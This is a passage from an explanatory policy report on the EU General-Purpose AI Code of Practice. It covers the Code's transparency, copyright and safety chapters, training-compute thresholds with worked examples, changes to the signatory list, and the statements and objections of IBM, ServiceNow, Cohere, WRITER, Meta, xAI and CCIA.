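# Enterprise AI vendors and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025

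## What the Code asks for and what a signature changes

IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere and WRITER, four companies that sell AI mainly to businesses, signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) in July and August 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed one of its three chapters. The Code is voluntary, but it describes ways to comply with a law that binds all these companies whether or not they sign.

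The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024, and part of it covers general-purpose AI models. These models, usually large language models, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. In its FAQ on these rules, the European Commission counts cloud access, downloads and integration into an application as placing a model on the market. So a vendor that ships its own model only inside business software is still a provider. A company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

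Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office, wrote the Code. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The process began in July 2024 and, by the Commission's count, involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and national governments.

### The duties and the three chapters

The consolidated text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider. Article 55 adds more for providers of systemic-risk models, the most advanced ones. The Code's chapters follow this division, with one gap.

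| Provision | Duty | Who owes it | Matching chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation ready for the authorities | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Transparency |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give documentation to companies that build on the model | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Transparency |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers | Copyright |
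| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | All providers | None |
| Article 55(1) | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Providers of systemic-risk models | Safety and Security |

The Act itself, rather than the Code, requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. Signatories must therefore still publish one, and publishing one does not show that a company follows the Code. Providers write the summary on a template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. It is the only item in the table that the law requires a provider to make public, which makes it unusually useful to anyone checking from outside.

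The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding. Its ten commitments include writing a framework for managing systemic risk, deciding against set criteria whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it, and sending the AI Office a report on each model before release. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, according to their statement on *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial site by one of the chapter's vice-chairs with the Code's full text. In practice, only the other two chapters matter for a company selling mid-sized models to businesses.

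### Documentation and copyright

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* contains one commitment, on documentation, divided into three measures. The first requires a signatory to record everything listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the market. The form is a template that covers how the company built and trained the model and its intended uses. The signatory must keep the record current and retain old versions until ten years after the model's release.

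The second measure covers access to the documentation. Signatories publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers (companies that build an AI system on someone else's model) can request information. Downstream providers should receive the parts of the documentation meant for them without asking. If they need more to understand the model's capabilities and limits, or to meet their own duties under the Act, the signatory has 14 days to supply it, barring exceptional circumstances. The AI Office, by contrast, has to make a request, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. Under the third measure, signatories check the documents for quality, keep them as evidence and protect them from unintended changes.

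Tick-boxes on the form mark who is entitled to each item. The AI Office can obtain the exact number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), while downstream providers get only a range, such as 5 to 15 billion. The energy used in training and the reasons behind key design choices are available only to the authorities, and hardware requirements only to downstream providers. Both groups learn the broad categories of data the provider used, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data.

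"Transparency" here therefore mostly means transparency towards a regulator and other developers. Oliver and Bommasani's text only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation. Ordinary business customers are in a weaker position than the chapter's title might suggest. A bank that builds its own system on a vendor's model counts as a downstream provider and can expect the documents, but a bank that only buys a finished assistant would have to negotiate for them in its contract.

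The Copyright chapter also has one commitment, to a copyright policy, with five measures under it. Some background helps. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. Most of the chapter is about respecting that boundary. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, signatories commit to:

- keep a copyright policy in a single document and make named people or teams responsible for it;
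- respect paywalls and other technical barriers when crawling the web, and leave out sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers;
- obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what to stay away from, along with other widely adopted machine-readable reservations;
- build in proportionate safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
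- give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically.

The crawling measures cover crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. The chapter has no comparable commitment for material that third parties scraped independently and the signatory later used, only a reminder that copyright law still applies. This excludes a lot of material, since ready-made datasets are a common source of training text. The drafters also state that following the chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

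### Which models count

Article 53 covers only general-purpose models, and the legal definition ("significant generality") doesn't help an engineer decide whether a given model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took. The Act itself sets a second threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can try to rebut the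 presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review".

For dense language models of the usual transformer design, the guidelines give a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the model afterwards. IBM's Granite 3.0 family makes a convenient example, because IBM published both inputs. The model card, IBM's *Granite 3.0 8B Base*, lists 8.1 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and IBM (2024) gave a matching figure of "over 12 trillion tokens" when it announced the family. That makes

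6 × (8.1 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23.

The model's compute is almost six times the first threshold, but it would have to be about seventeen times larger to reach the second, 10^25. The 30% error that the guidelines allow in such estimates is too small to change either result. For the second threshold, a provider must also count some work that the formula leaves out, such as generating private synthetic data, but that seems unlikely to multiply the total by seventeen.

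The other models in the family are closer to the threshold. The 2.5-billion-parameter version, trained on the same 12 trillion tokens, comes to 1.8 × 10^23, just above it. The Commission's worked examples include a model identified only as "Model F" with exactly these figures. Two smaller models activate only 400 million and 800 million parameters per token and were trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula is rougher for that design, but it gives 2.4 × 10^22 and 4.8 × 10^22, so by the rule of thumb they are not general-purpose models.

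Releasing a model openly can also remove some of the duties. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the two kinds of documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission reads the conditions for this exemption strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and its parameters, architecture and usage information must be public. A model does not qualify if its licence limits it to research or charges commercial users, or if it is available only on the provider's own paid platform. Providers may charge for optional support. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, and providers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a training-content summary.

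IBM, which signed the Code, released Granite 3.0 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. If those models meet the other conditions for exemption, the Act's documentation duties do not apply to them. Neither do the Transparency chapter's measures, because the drafters wrote the same exemption into the Code. Signing that chapter may therefore commit a vendor to very little for its open models, but it commits the vendor to all the chapter's measures for its closed models.

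### Signing and not signing

Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign, and so can a company that expects to become one. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, someone senior enough to bind the company completes a form and emails it in. There is no deadline. A company may leave out a chapter, but it then can't use the Code to help show compliance on that subject. A company that has no systemic-risk model and doesn't plan to have one may still sign up to the Safety and Security chapter, but should specify which of its models it will apply the measures to. A signatory can withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version.

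According to the same page, if a signatory had not put every measure in place straight after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily treat that as a broken commitment. It would assume good faith and help. The Commission gives the example of cybersecurity, where the work takes time. A company could therefore be on the list of signatories in August 2025 with much of the work still to do. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) likewise describes signatures as a signal of "intent to adhere".

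It is somewhat unclear how firmly a signature binds a company. Someone with power to bind the company must sign the form, yet the European Commission insists that the Code "does not impose obligations" and adds nothing to the Act. The most natural reading is that fines attach to breaches of the Act, and that a broken promise under the Code would count mainly as evidence of such a breach. Still, the 14-day deadline and the robots.txt rule appear nowhere in Article 53, so a signatory accepts more specific tests than those in the law, and in return knows roughly what the regulator will look at.

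The main benefit of signing the Code is in how the European Commission enforces the rules. The Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. It also predicts "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders". The Commission controls its own trust in signatories, but its guidelines contain no evidence on whether customers trust signatories more.

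The Code's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. European harmonised standards, once they exist, will have a stronger effect, because a company that meets them will be legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but their assessment covers only its text, not the conduct of any company that signed it.

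A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must prove compliance by other adequate means. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. Such a comparison makes the Code a reference point even for companies that rejected it. This applies to xAI for transparency and copyright, and to Meta for the whole Code. Non-signatories "may" also face more requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers) and more requests for access to test their models. These requests are not a penalty for declining to sign, but follow from the AI Office knowing less about how non-signatories work. Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office about a provider's breach of the Act whether or not that provider signed.

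### The timetable

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and a week later invited companies to sign it. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed it on 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. That was also the date set for the first public list of signatories. The legal duties began to apply on 2 August. Companies therefore had about three weeks between seeing the Code's final text and becoming subject to the duties, which partly explains the leniency over early gaps.

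For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this, and the promised good faith towards signatories with unfinished work applied only to that year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August 2026.

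Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as IBM's Granite 3.0, released in October 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers need not retrain these models to undo past choices where that is impossible, or reconstruct records of training data where the effort would be disproportionate. They must, however, disclose and justify the omissions in their copyright policy and training-content summary.

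## Who is on the official list of signatories

The AI Office updates its list of signatories in place on a web page, so earlier versions are available only as saved copies. The earliest copy, a PDF of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page from 4 August 2025, lists 26 names, including IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere and Writer, but not Meta. Below the list, the Commission separately notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the wording of this note is the same in every later copy.

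Published totals differ partly because only some include xAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) excluded it. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, gave a total of 29 in February 2026, which is consistent with 28 full signatories plus xAI. The European Commission's figure of about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026 is for a different code, on AI-generated content.

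### Changes since August 2025

| Copy of the page | Names, without xAI | Added since the previous copy | Gone since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
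| September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

The four enterprise vendors appear in every copy of the list, and their entries are unchanged except that Writer became WRITER. Re-AuditIA and re-inventa have similar names, but the Commission does not say whether they are the same organisation.

These are the dates when the page was archived, so the changes came earlier. The April copy of the European Commission's page may already have been out of date, because it does not mention the signatory taskforce that the AI Office announced in February. The newsletter's total suggests that the 28 names were listed by then. The eight organisations therefore left the list between early February and 1 August 2026, and probably after April if the April copy was current.

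The European Commission gives no reason for the removals on its page, and no public explanation has turned up elsewhere. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but a missing name doesn't prove a withdrawal, because the Commission lists only signatories that agree to appear. The shorter list was up by the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but nothing on the page connects the two. The latest known copy, from September, has the same 21 names.

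### What kinds of company signed

The Commission publishes only the signatories' names, not their countries, lines of business or models. Sorting the first 26 by business therefore requires judgement, and some of the boundaries between categories are rough.

| Main business | On the list in August 2025 | On the list in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise vendors | Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, Writer | The same four |
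| Large cloud companies | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | The same three |
| Consumer-facing model developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | The same two |
| European model developers | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Mistral AI, Pleias | The same six, plus Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA |
| Image models for business use | Bria AI | The same |
| No widely known general-purpose model | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Open Hippo, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |

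The last row is the least certain. A small company may have a model that few outsiders have heard of, and the Code is also open to companies that only expect to become providers. But ten of the first 26 names fall into this row, so the total probably overstated how many established model developers had signed. The row also accounts for every removal. Without it, the list grew from 16 names to 18 while the official total was falling, so the drop from 28 to 21 is poor evidence that model developers were turning away from the Code.

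Amazon and Microsoft are hard to separate from the enterprise vendors. Both sell to businesses on a far larger scale than ServiceNow or Cohere, and Euronews grouped IBM with them and Google as "big tech giants". The case for giving Amazon and Microsoft a separate row is that they also have large consumer businesses and their clouds are major outlets for other developers' models. Anthropic is also hard to classify because it has a well-known consumer chatbot but earns much of its revenue from businesses.

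Aleph Alpha could go in either of two rows. It is a German model developer, but *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a pivot from "frontier" models to AI for businesses, including fine-tuning other companies' models, which means training them further for a particular use. Fine-tuning rarely takes enough compute to make a company a provider under the Commission's guidelines.

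If "enterprise" meant selling mainly to businesses, the group would include Bria AI, Domyn and probably several others. The four enterprise vendors therefore aren't a distinct group on the list. They signed alongside most of the best-known American and European model developers. A customer comparing two of those developers will usually find both on it, so a signature only distinguishes a vendor from companies that aren't listed.

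### Who is missing

Meta is not on the list because it refused to sign, as it announced on 18 July 2025. By then, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, so Meta also declined the partial signature that xAI chose. The February newsletter notes that Chinese developers are absent too.

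Salesforce, SAP, NVIDIA and Databricks, four large suppliers of business software or chips, are also missing from every copy of the list. None of them appears to have announced a refusal. Signatories are listed only if they consent, so one of these companies could have signed privately, though it would have had little obvious reason to do so. The significance of their absence depends a good deal on what models they provide.

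SAP may have few models that the rules cover. SAP (2026) has introduced SAP-RPT-1, a model for structured business data, and SAP-ABAP-1, which works on code in ABAP, SAP's programming language. *Business AI with little training effort* (Mossdorf) describes SAP-RPT-1 as having two proprietary versions and one open-source version, and a different design from language models such as those behind ChatGPT. A model that makes predictions from business tables probably doesn't meet the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. SAP-ABAP-1 is harder to classify because code is a kind of text, but a model for one programming language may be too narrow to qualify.

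In a December 2025 customer FAQ, SAP (2025) promises to comply with the AI Act and mentions that it signed the EU AI Pact, a separate set of voluntary pledges that the AI Office developed to help companies prepare for the Act. A customer could easily confuse the Pact with the Code, which the FAQ does not mention. The FAQ is mostly about classifying the AI features in SAP's products by risk, and it directs customers who want documentation to their account team or SAP's Trust Center.

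NVIDIA is a clearer case of a provider that is not on the list. It has still published a training-content summary, the item outsiders can most easily check, for one of its Nemotron models. In the summary, NVIDIA names itself as the provider and its German subsidiary as its authorised representative.

NVIDIA also has a much larger model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* page describes it as a "frontier-scale general purpose reasoning and chat model" for deployment worldwide. The label means 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. By the Commission's formula, which is only rough for this design, such a model would reach the systemic-risk threshold after about

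10^25 ÷ (6 × 55 × 10^9) ≈ 30 trillion training tokens.

That is two and a half times what IBM used for Granite 3.0. Depending on how long NVIDIA trained the model, the Safety and Security chapter could be relevant to it, even though it isn't relevant to Granite.

Salesforce and Databricks have also released language models, including Salesforce's xGen and Databricks' DBRX. Their absence from the list shows at most that they haven't publicly adopted the Code. It isn't grounds for grouping them with Meta or assuming that they do less than the signatories to comply with the AI Act.

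### What an entry leaves open

The list does not give signing dates. IBM appears in the copy of 4 August 2025, so it had signed by then, but the list does not show when. Euronews reported that providers with a model already on the market "needed to sign before 1 August", but the European Commission only requested this. Companies added to the list later, such as Black Forest Labs, may have signed late, or may have signed earlier and only later agreed to be listed.

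It is also uncertain which chapters each company signed. The separate sentence about xAI suggests that everyone in the main list signed all three, but Aleph Alpha may be an exception. Three days before the list came out, Bertuzzi reported that the company would endorse the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* confirms that the company signed but does not name any chapters. The Commission lists the company without qualification. Either Aleph Alpha changed its plan, or the main list includes at least one partial signature that the Commission did not mark.

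The enterprise vendors' entries look exactly like Aleph Alpha's. Even if ServiceNow or Writer signed the Safety and Security chapter, the Commission publishes the list without showing which of their models they chose to cover. A customer therefore cannot tell from an entry whether the vendor has promised to apply that chapter to any model.

The Commission does not name any models either. Enterprise vendors often build on other companies' models as well as their own. IBM, for example, has offered Meta's Llama models on its watsonx platform alongside its own Granite models. IBM's signature covers the models that IBM itself provides, and Meta has not signed the Code. A vendor's signature is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which model a product uses.

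The Commission's list records that a company has committed to the code, but does not certify that the company has kept that commitment. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders about how weakly compliance is checked. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results. The letter concerned the most advanced models. The stakes are lower for an enterprise vendor's smaller models, but an outsider who has only the list is no better able to check compliance.

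### The Signatory Taskforce

Signing also gives a company access to a forum with the regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that on 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a taskforce to help signatories apply the Code consistently. Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026) reports that the taskforce had first met the previous Friday and that its members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

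The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which signatories may choose to join. Most have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). Members discuss how to put the commitments into practice and may comment on draft guidance, although this does not replace public consultation. The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year and can call more, on its own initiative or when members ask. It has published the rules of procedure and a list of members in a document called the Vademecum, and has promised to register meetings and release short summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. Because membership is optional, an enterprise vendor on the list of signatories may not be a member of the taskforce.

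The group has met far more often than the minimum. Its fourth meeting was on 17 July 2026, less than six months after the first. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that much of the meeting concerned the most advanced models. The group discussed how providers can use evidence of real-world use to assess systemic risk after release. It also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a provider advances its own models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office insisted that providers use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

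The copyright part of the meeting was more relevant to enterprise vendors. The AI Office went through the measure on robots.txt, under which signatories should also publish which crawlers they use and how they respect rightsholders' reservations. Outsiders should therefore be able to find this information on the website of any signatory that crawls the web for training data.

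## What the signers, Meta and xAI said

The Commission's list of signatories doesn't include their reasons for signing. Cohere, WRITER and ServiceNow each published an announcement about signing, while Meta and xAI gave their objections in short social media posts. IBM seems not to have published an announcement.

### The vendors' statements

Cohere went first, announcing on 24 July in *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) that it intended to sign once the EU had formally adopted the Code. It linked the decision to its "commercial and government customers". Cohere had taken part in the drafting and, like many others, had pressed for the Code to accommodate different technologies and business models. It wanted the same flexibility once the Code was in use, along with a level playing field for small and large companies.

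The drafters had already partly met this request. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, copyright measures should be proportionate to the provider's size, and smaller companies can put less detail into their safety reports. But the 14-day deadline for answering downstream providers is the same for everyone. The rest of Cohere's post is mostly about its security and AI-management certificates and earlier pledges, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Cohere didn't promise customers any new documents.

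WRITER's announcement of 1 August, by its general counsel, is the most legally careful of the three. Reynolds (2025), in *WRITER signs on to the EU’s Code of Practice*, called the Code a step towards "proportionate and responsible" regulation, but added that "compliance does not start and end" with it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), advised clients more bluntly that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". The Commission promises signatories more legal certainty, but not a guarantee.

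Reynolds also promised customers transparency about "the data you share with us", whereas the Transparency chapter covers how the provider built its model. The two overlap in one tick-box on the Model Documentation Form, where a provider indicates whether it trained the model on user data.

ServiceNow made the largest claims. In an undated announcement, it called itself "one of the first signatories", which is consistent with its place on the list of 4 August 2025. It told customers they would be using AI with "verifiable governance standards". It was also developing standardised documentation to help them with risk assessments, audits and questions from regulators or boards. Yet ServiceNow said that it already documented its models, had copyright safeguards and ran regular safety evaluations, and that signing "formalises these practices". By its own account, then, signing would mainly change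 how it presented this work.

The evidence that IBM signed is the Commission's list and a line in a slide deck. In *EU AI Act*, a talk given in Oslo on 4 September, IBM standards executive Friedrich (2025) described the company as "an early signatory" without giving a reason. Friedrich expected harmonised European standards to replace the Code in the long run, which suggests that at least some people at IBM regarded it as a stopgap. IBM's public-policy page, *Positions and associations*, doesn't mention the Code. AMD (2025), by contrast, announced on 20 August that its Silo AI unit had signed, but Silo AI doesn't appear in any known copy of the list.

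All three announcements connect signing the Code with trust, but none includes evidence that customers had asked vendors to sign. ServiceNow did describe how signing might help customers, by giving them documents that make their own audits easier. Whether that works depends on what the Code requires vendors to provide.

### ServiceNow's list against the text

ServiceNow named four "practical measures that matter to enterprises". The table compares them with the three chapters.

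| ServiceNow's item | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model documentation | Yes, unless the model has the open-source exemption | A copyright policy only | Further reports on the model and its risks |
| Data provenance and lineage tracking | Categories of data and a short account of how the provider obtained it | Rules for crawling, but no tracking of datasets | Checks for signs of tampering with training data |
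| Structured risk assessment | No | Safeguards against infringing outputs, but no assessment procedure | Yes |
| Bias detection and mitigation | A description of any measures applied to training data | No | Bias as a possible source of systemic risk |

The first item is accurate. The second is about half right. Data lineage usually means a record of where each dataset came from and how it was processed for use in the model. The Code requires much less. The provider ticks some categories and describes how it obtained and selected its data, with a recommended length of 300 words for the description. The form does cover the lineage of the model itself, because a provider that has modified another general-purpose model must name it. That entry may be more useful than the data entries to a buyer who wants to know whose model is inside a product.

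The Code requires structured risk assessment only in its Safety and Security chapter. ServiceNow would have no such obligation to its customers unless it had a systemic-risk model or had volunteered another model when it signed, and it mentioned neither.

The claim about bias is the weakest. Providers must describe their methods for addressing bias in training data "if any", so a company with none could say so and still complete the form. The Safety and Security chapter lists "discriminatory bias" among many model tendencies that might contribute to systemic risk, and gives non-discrimination as an example of an interest at stake. But bias isn't one of the four risks that providers under this chapter must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. No chapter sets out a procedure for detecting bias.

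ServiceNow may well do all four things. For an ordinary closed model, though, its signature commits it fully only to the first.

### What one customer would receive

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on a vendor's closed model. The insurer is then a downstream provider, and the vendor must give it part of the *Model Documentation Form* without waiting for a request. This part includes:

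- the model's name, release dates, general architecture and size range, and any models it derives from;
- the types and maximum sizes of input and output;
- the type of licence, the acceptable use policy, the intended or prohibited uses and the kinds of system the model suits;
- the hardware, software and other technical means needed to integrate it;
- the types of training data, the broad categories of source and the methods used to clean and process the data.

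This is enough to connect the model to a claims system and stay within the vendor's terms, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model will treat claimants well. The vendor tells only the authorities which subject areas, regions and languages the training data covers, and only if the AI Office asks. An insurer with Polish customers would learn that the vendor crawled the web and how it filtered the results, but not whether the training data included much Polish. The vendor also tells only the authorities how it chose its data, what measures it took against bias and unsuitable sources, how it trained the model and how much computing power it used.

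The form has no entry for the results of accuracy or safety tests. Even if the regular safety evaluations that ServiceNow mentioned are thorough, customers might never see the results through this form.

The insurer can use the 14-day rule to ask for more information. Questions about Polish or bias would probably qualify, but the vendor can still protect trade secrets, and the two sides may disagree about what information is necessary. If the assistant counts as a high-risk system under the Act, the national authority that checks it can obtain the vendor's restricted entries through the AI Office, and could then know more about the model than the company responsible for the system.

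If the model is open and exempt, as IBM's Granite models may be, the insurer relies on whatever the vendor chooses to publish, which may be more than the form would have provided. IBM promises "extensive transparency, including training data sources" on its *Granite trust, safety and security* page.

ServiceNow's promise of standardised documentation is credible for customers that build on its models. The word "verifiable" is harder to justify, because only the AI Office can demand most of the entries a sceptical customer would want to check.

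### The objections from Meta, xAI and CCIA

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July that the company would not sign the Code. He complained that the Code brings "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He didn't name any of these measures in the passages the press quoted. The Commission published its guidelines on the scope of the rules the same day, which may have reduced uncertainty about who has to comply, but not about the Code's measures.

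Kaplan also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* has the fullest quotation. The letter supports his position less than it seems to, because asking for more time is different from rejecting the Code. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, Mistral was among the European AI companies that had asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the Code anyway.

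xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes its post on X. xAI said it "supports AI safety", but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an over-reach. This is an odd pattern if the amount of work is what puts companies off. xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and turned down the two short ones.

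The trade body CCIA Europe had made a more detailed version of the same case on 10 July, the day the Code came out. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*, so it was speaking for future signatories as well as for Meta. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) is more useful than either company's post because it names measures, and these can be compared with the text:

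- **Complaints from rightsholders.** The Code does commit signatories to a complaints procedure. Article 53 requires only a copyright policy, so CCIA has a point.
- **Search engines.** CCIA complained of "specific requirements". The Code only encourages companies that run search engines to make sure that a site's opt-out from AI training doesn't harm its search listing.
- **New opt-out methods.** CCIA called the process vague, and it is. Signatories commit to respecting widely adopted methods that rightsholders and AI companies will agree on in future EU-level discussions, so they can't know in advance everything they have accepted.
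- **External evaluations.** Signatories with systemic-risk models must normally bring in independent evaluators. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't insist on outsiders. This measure has little bearing on a vendor of mid-sized models.

CCIA concluded that signatories would be "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicted that companies outside the Code would be worse off, with more paperwork and closer scrutiny. Which prediction is right depends mostly on how strictly the AI Office treats companies that didn't sign.

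### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Code's stated aim of helping providers meet their duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found the Code adequate. This doesn't settle the dispute with Meta, because a Code that is adequate for compliance may still require more than the law does. For example, the Commission could have found the Copyright chapter adequate with or without the complaints procedure. Kaplan and CCIA were objecting to such extra requirements.

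A better reply is that signing is voluntary. A company that finds the complaints procedure excessive can leave it out and show another way that its copyright policy is adequate. But a company that submits a gap analysis will still have to explain whatever it left out, so this reply is only partly convincing.

Some members of the European Parliament thought the Code did too little. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group of them, including Brando Benifei, the Parliament's co-rapporteur on the AI Act, objected to the last-minute removal of public transparency measures and to weaker provisions on risk. They said that the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty, a phrase Meta also used. Their complaint about public transparency matters more to ordinary business customers than Meta's complaint does, because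 a company buying a finished product could count on seeing only public documents.

### Why some signed and others didn't

Disagreement with the Code doesn't explain the split very well, because some signatories disagreed with it too. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned about "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets. CIO Dive (2025) quotes Microsoft's Nanna-Louise Linde, who said the company was signing to build trust in its models but called the AI Act "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification". Google and xAI had similar worries about copyright, but only Google signed the copyright chapter.

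The vendors' appeal to customers is documented, most clearly in ServiceNow's case, but it is an inference that customers' demands led them to sign. CIO Dive cites a survey by Acrolinx, a software company, in which nearly three-quarters of senior leaders said inconsistent terminology made compliance harder. This suggests some demand for standard documents, but it isn't evidence that anyone chose a vendor because it had signed the Code. ServiceNow and IBM also have a more direct interest in signing. ServiceNow's announcement recommends its AI Control Tower, and much of Friedrich's talk was about watsonx.governance, IBM's software for managing AI compliance. It would be awkward to sell such products while refusing the Code, though neither company has given that as a reason.

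The rules place much lighter duties on signatories without a systemic-risk model. This probably explains much of why the enterprise vendors signed. No vendor said that it influenced its decision, although WRITER's praise for "proportionate" regulation may be a hint. Lighter duties can't explain the whole pattern, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed despite having some of the most advanced models.

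**Open release.** Publishing a model's parameters, or weights, doesn't by itself separate Meta from the signatories, because IBM and Mistral do it too. Size may matter more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the drafters of the Model Documentation Form happened to use as their example of a model name, has 405 billion parameters. By the Commission's formula it would reach the systemic-risk threshold after

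10^25 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 trillion training tokens,

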